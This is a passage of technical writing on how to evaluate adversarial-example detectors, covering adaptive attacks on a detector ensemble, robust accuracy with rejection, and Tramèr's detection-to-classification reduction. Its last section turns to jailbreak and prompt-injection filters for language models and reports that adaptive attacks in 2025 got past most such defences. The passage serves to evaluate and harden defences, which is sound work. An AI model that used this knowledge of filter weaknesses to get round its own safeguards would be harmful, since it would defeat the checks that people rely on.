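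Granese and colleagues reply that such an attacker needs full access to every member of the combination, and that an operator can always add another. They think a more realistic attacker combines known methods without knowing the detector. That may be true of many attackers today, but relying on it makes the protection depend on secrecy, and Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded without access to the trained detector. Retraining the four networks on adaptive attacks helped only partly. In the L∞ setting with ε = 0.25, it raised the combination's AUROC to 0.546.

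### Scoring the classifier and the detector together

AUROC measures only the detector, but an attacker has to both fool the classifier and evade the detector. Suppose two systems each classify 100 clean images correctly and raise no false alarms. In the first, an attack fools the classifier on all 100 images and the detector catches 90% of them, so 10 attacks get through. In the second, the classifier is more robust and is fooled on only 40 images, and the detector catches 80% of those, so eight get through. The second system is safer, even though its detector has a lower true positive rate.

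Robust accuracy with rejection measures the whole system. Let the model f either name a class or reject the input, written ⊥. The measure is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly when they are clean, and either classifies correctly or rejects under every allowed perturbation:

$$\mathrm{RA}_{\perp}(\epsilon)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\left[f(x_i)=y_i\ \text{ and }\ f(x_i+\delta)\in\{y_i,\perp\}\ \text{ for every }\|\delta\|\le\epsilon\right]$$

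False alarms on clean images count as errors, so a model can't score well by rejecting every input. The measure also requires a fixed threshold, which makes it closer than AUROC to what an operator experiences. As with ordinary robust accuracy, attacks give only an upper bound on this measure.

The measure counts every rejected perturbation as a success, however small, so a model that accepted the exact test images but rejected them after an invisible change to one pixel would get a perfect score. In use, that model would reject almost any photograph with a little camera noise, and an attacker who only wanted to block other people's images could do so easily. Papers that use the measure should therefore also report how often the model rejects images with small, harmless changes.

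### Tramèr's reduction

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, if computing time doesn't matter, a model that can reject inputs can be turned into a classifier that never rejects. If the model has a certain robust accuracy at perturbation size ε, the classifier has at least the same robust accuracy at ε/2. Rejecting manipulated images is therefore easier than classifying them correctly by at most a factor of two in perturbation size.

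The classifier receives an image z, which an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2 from a clean image x, and works as follows:

1. Run the original model on z. If it names a class, give that answer.
2. If it rejects z, search all images within ε/2 of z for one that it doesn't reject, and give the class it assigns to that image.

The search always finds an image when the original model is robust on x, because x is within ε/2 of z and the model accepts x. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of z, so it is at most ε from x. Within that distance, the original model either rejects an image or classifies it correctly. It did not reject this image, so its answer is correct.

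The argument comes from coding theory, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a model with rejection that is robust at ε. The new model's accuracy on clean images may, however, fall to the original classifier's robust accuracy.

Nobody could run this classifier on a real network, since the search in the second step is as hard as finding the best possible adversarial example, but the reduction is useful for checking claims. Suppose a paper reports a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95% ordinary accuracy, and a detector that catches 95% of attacks at ε = 8/255 with 5% false alarms. At most 5% of images are misclassified when clean, 5% are wrongly rejected and 5% are open to an undetected attack. If those rates held against every possible attack, robust accuracy with rejection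 would be at least 85%, and the reduction would give a classifier with at least that robust accuracy at 4/255. The best known classifier trained without extra data had about 79% when Tramèr wrote, so these ordinary-looking detection results would imply a record in a field where progress is slow.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known, and none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Later tests broke many of the 14 completely.

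The same check works on the minimax combination. At an L∞ perturbation of 0.25, the combination caught 95% of the manipulated CIFAR-10 images while flagging 8.8% of ordinary ones, and the classifier was right on 93.3% of clean test images. If the detection rate held for all attacks of that size, subtracting the missed attacks (5%), false alarms (8.8%) and classification errors (6.7%) from 100% would leave a robust accuracy with rejection of at least 79.5%. That would imply a classifier with 79.5% robust accuracy at ε = 0.125, whereas the best model on the early RobustBench list had 66.56% at about a quarter of that perturbation size. The detection result was therefore very unlikely to hold for new attacks, which one could have known without designing any, and the adaptive tests confirmed that it did not.

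The check can give reason to doubt a claim but can't prove it false, because an impossibly slow classifier might well be more robust than any practical one. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use unlimited computing time to gain robustness, that much evidence suggests the limiting factor is training data, and that his construction needs no more data than the original detector. For some artificial problems, researchers have proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that learning a robust classifier takes too much computation, and the reduction doesn't rule out a fast robust detector for those problems.

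Limits on classifiers that hold regardless of computing time carry over to detectors. If no classifier for some task can combine high ordinary accuracy with robustness at ε, no detector can combine them at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper prints ε/2 for the detector, but the theorem gives 2ε.) Certified results also fit the theory closely. The paper cites a certified detector for CIFAR-10 whose provable error is within 3% of what the reduction predicts from the best certified classifier.

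### Filters for language models

The same question applies to classifiers that screen prompts for jailbreaks or hidden instructions. If researchers split one dataset at random into training and test prompts, both parts share its topics, formatting and often its templates. A filter can then get a high AUROC by recognising the dataset's style instead of the attack. Researchers can prevent this by leaving one whole dataset out of training at a time and testing on it. Tests of robustness predictors should hold out whole families of models for the same reason. The harmless prompts in the test should also come from datasets left out of training, because a filter that has learned the style of one harmless collection may raise many false alarms on another.

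Even a held-out dataset contains only attacks that people wrote without seeing the filter being tested. In 2025, researchers used adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a specific defence, to get past most of the language-model defences they tested, including trained input filters.
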